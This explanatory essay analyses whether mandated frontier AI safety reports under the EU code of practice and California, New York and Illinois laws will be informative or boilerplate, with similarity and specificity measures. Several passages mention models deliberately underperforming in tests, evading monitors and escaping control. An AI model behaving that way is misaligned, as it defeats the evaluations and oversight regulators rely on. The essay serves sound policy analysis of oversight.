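# Will mandatory frontier AI safety reports be informative or boilerplate?

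## What is a frontier safety report, and when is one boilerplate?

A frontier safety report is a document in which an AI company describes which dangers it tested one of its most capable models for, what it found and which safeguards it put in place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computation to build and can power many applications. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines the term more precisely. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Computation is only a proxy for capability, so the state's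 Department of Technology must review the definition every year.

Developers write about these models in two main kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a particular model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy for all of a company's models that sets out in advance which capabilities would count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model shows them. The new rules add two documents similar to the system card. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. US state laws require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and in California a system card can serve as one. Here, "safety report" means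 any system card, Model Report or transparency report.

While reporting was voluntary, each developer decided what to report, how to lay it out and when to publish. A July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had committed to safety testing and written protocols. The practice was also spreading, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. But a developer could report a chemical-weapons test in one card and leave it out of the next, or release a model in spring and its card in summer, without breaking any rule. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the industry had not settled on norms of transparency and that opacity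 was "systemic" in key areas.

### Two expectations of a reporting duty

California's legislature hoped mandatory reports would be informative. In the opening findings of SB 53, it credits the major developers with voluntarily making safety frameworks an industry practice, but objects that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Its remedy, in the words that AGORA reproduces, is "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which should give government and the public "timely and accurate information". Senator Scott Wiener adds that turning voluntary commitments into law creates a level playing field, presumably because a developer who tests thoroughly and reports candidly takes on expense and some embarrassment that a quieter rival avoids. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents structured transparency as a way to build the evidence for later regulation.

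Bommasani and colleagues, whose advice California drew on, argue that requiring companies to publish is only the first step toward transparency. They say policymakers also have to set clear standards for what companies publish, and an independent party has to check the claims. Their motto is "trust but verify".

Pessimism about mandated disclosure predates frontier AI models. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines laws that require one party to give information to another. It reports a search of the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, which found several hundred such mandates, and surveys empirical studies of whether they help anyone. Its subjects include loan terms, consent to surgery, consumer contracts, police warnings to suspects and campus crime figures. The paper concludes that mandated disclosure chronically fails, and that failure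 is built into the technique because success depends on lawmakers, disclosers and readers all doing a long series of difficult things right. A later summary, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislatures use disclosure mandates too often because the mandates cost the treasury nothing, show that the legislature has acted, and meet little resistance from companies that fear harsher regulation. Legislatures add items after each new scandal and rarely remove any. To list exact items, drafters must already know what will matter, and they are most likely to know once the information is no longer news. It became easier to write a clear cigarette warning, for example, once everybody knew that smoking was dangerous. A vague standard avoids that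 problem but leaves companies guessing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider predict that companies that are guessing and afraid of enforcement will disclose too broadly to protect themselves, so they can produce useless text without acting in bad faith.

A discloser acting in bad faith can obey the letter of a mandate while defeating its purpose, as the professors' examples show. One unit of the University of Michigan hospital used a single consent statement for all its different procedures and handed it to patients just before the procedures began. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. More often, they presented the incentives as rewards for better care. European law required drug leaflets to list all adverse effects, but in one study 40% of the leaflets gave no idea of how likely any of those effects was.

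Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, though, depends on who reads the disclosures. They have in mind borrowers, patients and criminal suspects, who face an unfamiliar decision once, under stress, with too much to read and many other disclosures competing for their attention. Safety reports are instead read by regulators, researchers, journalists and companies that build on the models. Ben-Shahar and Schneider considered the theory that a few expert readers can discipline disclosers on everyone's behalf, but they doubted it. They argued that experts can get the information without a mandate, and that consumer watchdogs rely mostly on feedback and their own tests. This is less convincing for frontier models. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but most of them cannot repeat the tests that the developer ran before release with the safeguards switched off, or see how a company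 uses a model internally. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's arguments about lawmakers and disclosers do not depend on who the readers are, and almost all of them apply to safety reports too.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, answered them in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He accepts many of the failures they cite but rejects their generalisation. He argues that certified financial reports probably reduce fraud, and that they give investors and prosecutors something to act on when a company lies. Greenhouse-gas reporting may push a firm to examine itself even if the public never reads the figures. He also objects that the professors lump together text that governments demand and text that lawyers write to protect a company, such as the long terms for Apple's iTunes. Safety reports blur that distinction, because lawyers may well draft the mandated text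 to protect the company. Orts's most relevant example here may be the tax return, a mandated disclosure on a fixed form that goes to a trained reader who can ask for the receipts.

### Boilerplate and standard form are different things

Boilerplate is text so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report, or in the same company's report next year. US securities regulators apply nearly this test to risk factors, the section of an annual report that lists what could harm the business. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, describe how a reviewer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) challenged Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, for stating that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer wrote that it was "not readily apparent" why "such risk would be unique to you".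 The statement was true, but it was also true of practically every other company with a pension fund.

Specificity is the share of a text made up of checkable details, such as names, amounts, dates and results. Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two reports reflects a difference between the models rather than between the reporting methods. If one developer gives its model a single attempt at each question of a biology test and another allows ten, the gap between their scores may have little to do with how much biology the models know. Campus crime figures had the same problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call them notoriously unreliable because colleges first have to decide what counts as a crime. Timeliness is whether the report reaches its reader before the decision it should inform. A system card published on release day can help a customer who is choosing a model next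 month, but not an official who wanted to object before release.

A report can have some of these properties without the others, and any report can be late. A statutory form might have a row for each test and columns for the date, the tester, the number of attempts and the score. A developer who fills it in honestly produces a report that is standardised, specific and, if everyone runs the tests the same way, comparable. If the developer instead enters "assessed, no significant concern" in every row, the report is equally standardised but the reader learns almost nothing from it. Free-form cards vary just as widely. A long one may contain many results that are hard to compare because its developer invented the tests and nobody else runs them, while another may contain only assurances.

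A fixed requirement also doesn't guarantee a fixed text. Even the familiar warning that American police must read to suspects varies. Surveys that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite found 945 distinct versions in 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words.

### How researchers measure boilerplate

No one can read tens of thousands of annual reports closely, so accounting researchers have written software that scores them on several separate properties. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) tracks boilerplate, specificity, "stickiness" (text carried over from last year's report) and "redundancy" (repetition within one report) in US annual reports. Three calculations cover most of what matters for safety reports.

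To see how far a report repeats its predecessor, researchers often use cosine similarity. The software counts how often each word occurs in each report and compares the two sets of counts:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in report $A$, and $b_i$ is the number of times it occurs in report $B$. The result is 1 when both reports use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. Word order and length don't affect the result, so a report pasted twice into one file has a similarity of 1 with the original.

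The measure of specificity comes from Hope and colleagues. It is a simple fraction:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{named particulars}}{\text{total words}}$$

The particulars are names of people, places and organisations, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates. A trained program finds them in the text. In the paper's example, the sentence "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two particulars in nine words, so it scores 0.22. A version that mentions a geographic segment and a supplier without naming them scores zero. As a check, accounting students graded a random sample of risk factors by hand, and their grades correlated highly with the program's scores.

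The third calculation measures how much of a report's wording is shared by most filers. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, measured boilerplate in a similar way in the annual reports of more than 15,000 non-US companies from 42 countries. Software splits every report into short sequences of words, typically four, and marks the sequences that appear in a large share of all reports. The boilerplate score is the fraction of a report's words that are in sentences containing a marked sequence. The researcher has to choose what share counts as "large".

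### A worked example

Both of the following sentences are invented, and so is the laboratory. They describe the same test.

> Generic (invented): We tested the model for biological risk with outside experts and found the risk acceptable.

> Specific (invented): In March 2026 we tested the model for biological risk with experts from Corvane Laboratory, and 12% of its protocols worked.

The generic sentence has 15 words and no particulars, so its specificity is 0. The specific sentence has 21 words and three particulars (a date, an organisation and a percentage), which gives 3/21, or about 0.14.

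The generic and specific sentences share ten words: "we", "tested", "the", "model", "for", "biological", "risk", "with", "experts" and "and". The generic sentence uses "the" and "risk" twice and the specific one uses them once, so the products of the word counts, which form the numerator of the similarity formula, add up to 12. The squared counts add up to 19 for the generic sentence and 21 for the specific one.

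$$\text{similarity}=\frac{12}{\sqrt{19}\,\sqrt{21}}\approx 0.60$$

Some of that overlap comes from small words such as "we", "the", "for" and "and". Removing them lowers the figure to about 0.52, so similarity scores from two studies are comparable only if both prepared their texts in the same way.

Suppose that each developer reports again a year later. The first repeats the generic sentence word for word, so the similarity is 1. The second repeats the specific sentence with a new date, March 2027, and a new result, 31% instead of 12%. Nineteen of its 21 words are the same, so the similarity is 19/21, or about 0.90. A program that flagged everything above 0.85 as stale would flag both, although the second developer has disclosed that its model's success rate on a dangerous task has more than doubled.

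The shared-phrase measure has a similar flaw. If most developers write "tested the model for", every word of both sentences counts as boilerplate, including the words "Corvane Laboratory". A successful standard form for safety reports would produce this kind of repetition. The legislators who wrote SB 53 should therefore hope to see high similarity and many shared phrases, provided that the particulars inside the common wording change from model to model. The two measures of repetition mean little without the measure of specificity. Shared phrases are also harder to interpret when there are few developers. A phrase that thousands of companies use is probably a convention, but a dozen developers may share one because six of them hired the same testers.

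Specificity is also an imperfect measure. "The model solved 14 of 40 tasks" is easy to check, but it scores zero under Hope and colleagues' definition because their list excludes plain counts. The same definition gives a high score to a paragraph containing the developer's street address, which tells readers nothing about risk. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, a later experiment with investors, defines specificity as references to names of objects and quantitative values, so it would count the task result.

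None of these scores depends on whether a sentence is true. Changing 12% to 2% in the invented example would leave the specificity at 3/21, however many protocols actually worked. Repetition isn't a sign of falsehood either. A company that has kept the same safeguard for two years can describe it in the same words, and paraphrasing the description would lower the similarity score without telling readers anything new. Hope and colleagues point out that readers can verify specific text afterwards. Someone at Corvane Laboratory could contradict the 12%, for example, but not the word "acceptable". Hope and colleagues also limit their measure to the detail a company gives about risks it has decided to disclose, so a safety report would not score lower on specificity for leaving out biological weapons altogether.

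## What must a Model Report under the EU code contain, and who reads it?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which mostly means the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties in Article 55(1): evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure physical and digital security. Only the duty on incidents mentions reporting. The Model Report, which is required even if no incident has occurred, comes from a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act.

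The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although the European Commission is reviewing the figure. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A specialist office can read a dozen detailed reports closely, but it would probably have to skim several hundred.

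### Who has to write one

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. According to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing makes supervision more predictable. The Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code.

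CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", which is stronger than the code's wording. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could therefore write something under every heading of a Model Report and still be in breach.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must produce Model Reports but has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Most of the chapter is irrelevant to signatories whose models pose no systemic risk.

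Meta isn't among the signatories. A company that hasn't signed the code has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about its methods. Its filing doesn't have to follow the headings of a Model Report, so it may be hard to compare with a signatory's, although a gap analysis would at least cover the same measures.

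The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Covington (2025), a law firm, quotes the Commission's promise that, during the year in between, the AI Office would assume good faith and work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code. A thin Model Report from that year may therefore reflect the grace period more than the code. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafting chairs gave as examples of the most advanced models.

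### What the report has to contain

Commitment 7 of the code sets out what a Model Report must contain in five measures, 7.1 to 7.5. Smaller companies may give less detail, and any signatory may refer to documents the AI Office already has. One report may cover several models if the risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's architecture, training method and training data, what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also explain how people use the model, including any use inside the company to build, oversee or test other models, and how the available versions differ in their risks and safeguards. Stock phrases could cover much of this, because the description of the model only has to be "high-level". For example, "a large neural network trained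 on public and licensed data" would fit nearly every signatory. But the company must also provide the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, which is the text the model receives before a user writes anything. General wording cannot replace the prompt, because the report must include the text itself.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The company must state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

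A company could write much of this section once and reuse it. "The remaining risks fall within our acceptance criteria" could be written about any model in any year, and it is easier to write because the company sets the criteria in its own safety framework. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that companies partly control. She also argues that companies don't have to disclose, as decisions, what they count as safe, which evaluations they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. She slightly overstates the lack of disclosure, since Measure 7.2 requires an account of the decision to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of their key decisions and provide them on request. But neither measure mentions the decision to stop testing.

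Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk clauses", under which a company might loosen those criteria because a competitor has released a capable and possibly unsafe model. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

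The conditions for failure may be the most revealing part of Measure 7.2. A company could write "if the model's capabilities change materially", but the code already requires an update in that case, so this would add nothing. A more useful condition might be "if testers get past the biology filter in more than 2% of attempts". An outsider could check it, and the company would have to update its report once it came true, which gives a cautious company reason to prefer the vague version.

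Measure 7.3 requires companies to provide the evidence. A company can't easily leave out a whole category of danger, because the code requires every company to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Each company must also add any other systemic risks it identifies and explain how it looked for them.

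For each risk, the company must describe how the harm could happen and estimate how large the risk is. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example with better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless in tests. The code requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people they fear will misuse the model, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

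The report must also give all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. It must describe the tasks, how the company ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with those of other versions of the model and, where that makes sense, of humans. If two companies allowed different numbers of attempts at each question, the reader would at least know why the scores aren't comparable.

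Stock phrases help a company least here, because it can't just write "assessed, no significant concern". It must supply the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples must be random so the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. An expert can often tell from five samples whether the tasks resemble real misuse, whether the model was refusing rather than failing, and whether the scoring makes sense.

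Five samples are much less useful for finding rare behaviour. If a model tries to evade its monitors in 5% of test runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one attempt is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

The AI Office would therefore have a more than 75% chance of seeing no attempt. It would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The code partly makes up for this by requiring a company to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, whether or not it was randomly selected. The company must also supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks, though the AI Office has to suspect something before it asks.

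Measure 7.3 also covers safeguards, and some of its requirements are more demanding than others. A company must list all its safety measures and their limitations. The code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. This is more specific than "no safeguard is perfect", which any company can truthfully write. For security, the company must name the attackers it wants to keep out and explain any departure from the code's list of protections. It must also give a high-level description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Such plans are easy to write in general terms and, according to the code's recitals, may change.

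The company must also describe the access and resources that its own testers and outside evaluators received. Writing only that they had "appropriate access" would be boilerplate. Readers would learn more if the company specified whether the testers could use a version without safeguards and how many days they had. They could then compare the number of days with the code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

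Measure 7.4 requires the company to attach or link to any available reports from outside evaluators and independent security reviewers. These are the parts of a Model Report that the company doesn't write. However, existing confidentiality agreements can limit what it attaches, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. If no outsider tested the model, the company must show either that the model is no riskier than an earlier one (a claim with its own rules) or that it searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies might often say they couldn't find a suitable evaluator, but they would need to support this with details of the search, such as a public call that stayed open for 20 business days.

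Measure 7.5 requires companies to report anything in the model's development, release or use that materially changes the wider risk landscape. A company might have found a more efficient architecture, a new way to improve capabilities with scale, or a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites. It might also have noticed that the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken safeguards that rely on reading it. A company could write "We are aware of no material changes" for almost any model, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong because the company may be the only one that knows about a discovery.

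### When it has to arrive

Measures 7.6 and 7.7 set the deadlines. "Business days" exclude weekends and holidays, so 15 of them are about three weeks.

| Event | What the company owes the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It places a new model on the EU market | A full Model Report | By the time of release |
| It uses the option to delay the report | An interim report, then the full one | Interim report without delay, full report up to 15 business days late |
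| It deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for accepting the risk | A completed update | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines that case, such as a serious incident | A completed update | Within a "reasonable" time after the company learns of it |
| It approves an update internally | Access to the updated report | Within five business days |
| Six months pass for one of its most capable models | An updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

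The AI Office may not have the Model Report before release. It should have the company's safety framework about a week before release, since the company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of approval. But the framework contains the company's general rules, not the new model's results. The deadline for the first Model Report also depends on when the model reaches the market, so a company could use a model internally for months before it had to give anyone a report.

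The option to delay the report makes this gap longer. Only companies that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can use it, and their interim report needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. So for up to three weeks after release, the AI Office may have the argument that the model is safe without the test results behind it. Those two measures are also among the easier ones to satisfy with general language.

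The deadline for updates is looser when the company didn't cause the problem. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards has a "reasonable" time to revise the report, and the five business days begin only when it has approved the revision under its own procedures. Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a death within ten. After an accident, the AI Office will probably learn the basic facts from the incident report well before it receives a revised safety case.

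A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one. The update is also required only for a company's most capable models on the market. A developer that replaces its leading model every few months may therefore write many first reports and very few scheduled updates.

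Each update must include a changelog, with a version number and date, that describes what changed and why. The changelog can help readers find a new test result that similarity software would miss in an otherwise unchanged report, but only if its entries are more specific than "updated evaluation results".

### Lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models

The code lets companies do less for models that add little risk beyond that of an earlier model. The company first picks a "safe reference model". This must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment and had a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must have detailed knowledge of the reference model and no reason to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. Under the code, a company is presumed to have this detailed knowledge of a model it built.

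The company then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The company must leave a wide enough margin for mistakes in these measurements.

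A model that passes the comparison with a reference model for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk the company has identified, it doesn't need a six-monthly update either. The company can also skip the public summary. It must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped.

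A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because companies normally release one when it scores higher than the last. A smaller and cheaper version of the flagship could easily qualify, and the AI Office might learn little from a full set of new tests for it. The rule has two weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the standard of safety even if the AI Office has never received a report on it. The rule also does not clearly prevent a company from using each model as the reference for the next, so a series of seemingly minor increases could add up to a large one.

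### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. A company can't black out test results just because they are commercially sensitive or embarrassing. The company sends the report through a secure platform called EU SEND. Samwald and colleagues note in the code's recitals that the Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit.

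The AI Office can also ask for more than the Model Report. Under Measure 10.1, companies must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release and provide them on request. The Act separately gives the Commission power to demand information, a power it first used in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of those demands concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

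The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company will make the first judgement. The company may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards, and it must protect sensitive commercial information. The summary must still include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

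That standard is low enough that one generic sentence for each risk, with a few lines on safeguards, might pass as a summary. The public version need not include random samples, scoring methods or the conditions under which the safety case would fail. A company could therefore comply with the code while giving the AI Office a specific report and the public a formulaic one.

The split also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the duty works. Researchers can measure similarity and specificity only in text they can obtain. If they find the summaries generic, they will have learned little about the full reports. Companies are free to publish more, and Measure 7.7 allows them to give the AI Office access through a public link. A detailed system card could then serve as much of the Model Report, provided it covered everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5.

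In September 2026 the Commission's page on the code listed the signatories but did not list Model Reports or link to summaries of them. Readers could not tell from the page which models had a report, or whether a company without a summary had judged one unnecessary, claimed the exemption for similarly safe models, or simply failed to publish one.

### Headings but no form

The European Commission appears to have issued no template for Model Reports, although it has published forms for other documents. It tells companies how to submit the reports through EU SEND, but its guidelines page mentions no template for their contents. The code's transparency chapter comes with a form for documenting models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission added a template for serious incidents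 on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the information the code requires.

Like a tax return, Eric Orts's example, a Model Report has a trained reader who can ask for supporting evidence. But companies get a list of topics rather than a fixed form, so two companies can cover every topic with different tests, units and layouts. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that the current rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and how they report them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes the evaluations difficult to compare.

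More detailed guidance is possible within the present code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. A similar document for Commitment 7 could specify how to report the number of attempts, the elicitation method or the human baseline. For now, companies that want a template can use private ones, such as the sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models. That framework includes a section on Model Reports. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027, and the Office may issue guidance before then.

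## What must the US state transparency reports contain?

Under the EU code, developers give the AI Office a detailed report, but the public gets very little information. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their transparency reports, but they require much less detail than the EU code does. None of the three state laws requires an official to check the reports.

The laws share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state to use the "same core regulatory template". The clauses on transparency reports match almost word for word, so software that looks for shared phrases would score most of them as boilerplate. The repetition helps developers because one report can serve all three states.

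*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these laws and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus. That consensus is about publishing safety frameworks, which are longer and more demanding than the transparency reports that accompany them.

### Who has to publish, and from when

All three laws use California's definition of a frontier model, which sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. For example, a hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's model does not have to produce a report.

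A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes a small laboratory owned by a big corporation, but not a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells little, although the start-up may be training equally capable models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly accounts for this problem by requiring the Department of Technology's yearly review to consider whether the definition covers "well-resourced" developers.

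California's duties have applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law much more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in early July 2026. Digital Policy Alert and the law firm Latham & Watkins both say it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the firm adds that some duties begin only in 2028. Under the enrolled text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a registration statement from 1 January 2027, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor until 1 January 2028.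 The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it presumably takes effect with the act in 2027.

If so, for one year Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California defines large developers in the same way and already requires them to publish a framework.

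### Seven facts that say nothing about danger

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven facts about a new model. The entries in the right-hand column below are invented and show about the least a developer could write.

| Required item | A minimal entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | Its address |
| A way for people to contact the developer | An email address |
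| Release date | Released on 4 March 2027 |
| Languages the model supports | English and Spanish |
| Kinds of output | Text |
| Intended uses | General-purpose assistance |
| General restrictions on use | Users must follow our usage policy |

Apart from the two addresses, these entries contain 17 words. They are easy to compare across developers, since "text" means the same thing in every report, and developers publish them on time. But they mostly give basic product details, with no safety warnings. Only the last two items could reveal anything about risk, and a developer can answer both with phrases that would fit any competitor's model.

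A frontier developer below the revenue threshold need only include the seven facts in its report. It could train a model with dangerous capabilities and release it without mentioning those capabilities. It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties for breaking the rules on reports and statements apply only to large developers.

### Four summaries from large developers

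A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. None of the acts defines "summary" or sets a minimum length. A reluctant developer might try this:

Here is an invented example of a minimal report: "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework. The model did not reach any of our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part. Our safety committee approved the release."

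That is 30 words with a specificity of zero, yet it has a sentence for each item. An attorney general could argue that the second sentence gives a conclusion and not a summary of results. The developer could reply that the act asks for nothing more precise. A more forthcoming developer could answer the first three items like this:

> A fuller version (invented) might read: "In February 2027 we ran four tests for biological weapons and two for loss of control. The model scored 61% on the hardest biology test, where expert biologists averaged 48%. Corvane Laboratory ran that test with the safeguards switched off."

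Even this version leaves out much of what a Model Report must contain, such as the number of attempts, the elicitation method and random samples of the model's answers. A reader still couldn't tell whether another company's 55% on a similar test came from a safer model or a stricter test.

The sentence about outside evaluators in the minimal version is short but useful. "No outside evaluators took part" is an admission that readers can check and compare with a competitor's answer, while "Outside experts supported our assessment" gives them almost no information. The state laws don't require a developer to use outside evaluators before releasing a model, but the EU code does unless the developer can justify not using them.

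The developer also decides much of what it assesses. It must summarize only the assessments it carried out under its own framework, and that framework sets the thresholds. "The model did not reach any of our thresholds" therefore means little to someone who hasn't read the framework, and not much more to someone who has if the framework defines a threshold as "a significant increase in risk".

New York's frameworks may be clearer than California's. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and its security. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The Act's clause on transparency reports does not include the phrase "in detail", but a more detailed framework would make a short report easier to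 interpret.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the reports further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
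- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The EU code's list of mandatory risks includes manipulation of large populations, which is missing here. Because of the condition about human oversight, a developer could reasonably conclude that a model that helps a team of human hackers falls outside the second category, and omit test results for that ability from the report. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. A developer can cite this exclusion to argue that a model that answers alarming questions about pathogens poses no catastrophic risk, and readers will find that claim hard to judge without seeing the questions.

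### Publication on release day

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Unlike the EU, the states don't let developers send the full report up to 15 business days late. Some system cards came out weeks after their models when reporting was voluntary. In California, a developer that did this now would break the law unless it had published the required facts and summaries elsewhere on time.

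Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a few selected companies seems to count. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to help develop or test it does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. As under the EU code, a developer can therefore rely on a model internally for months before publishing the report.

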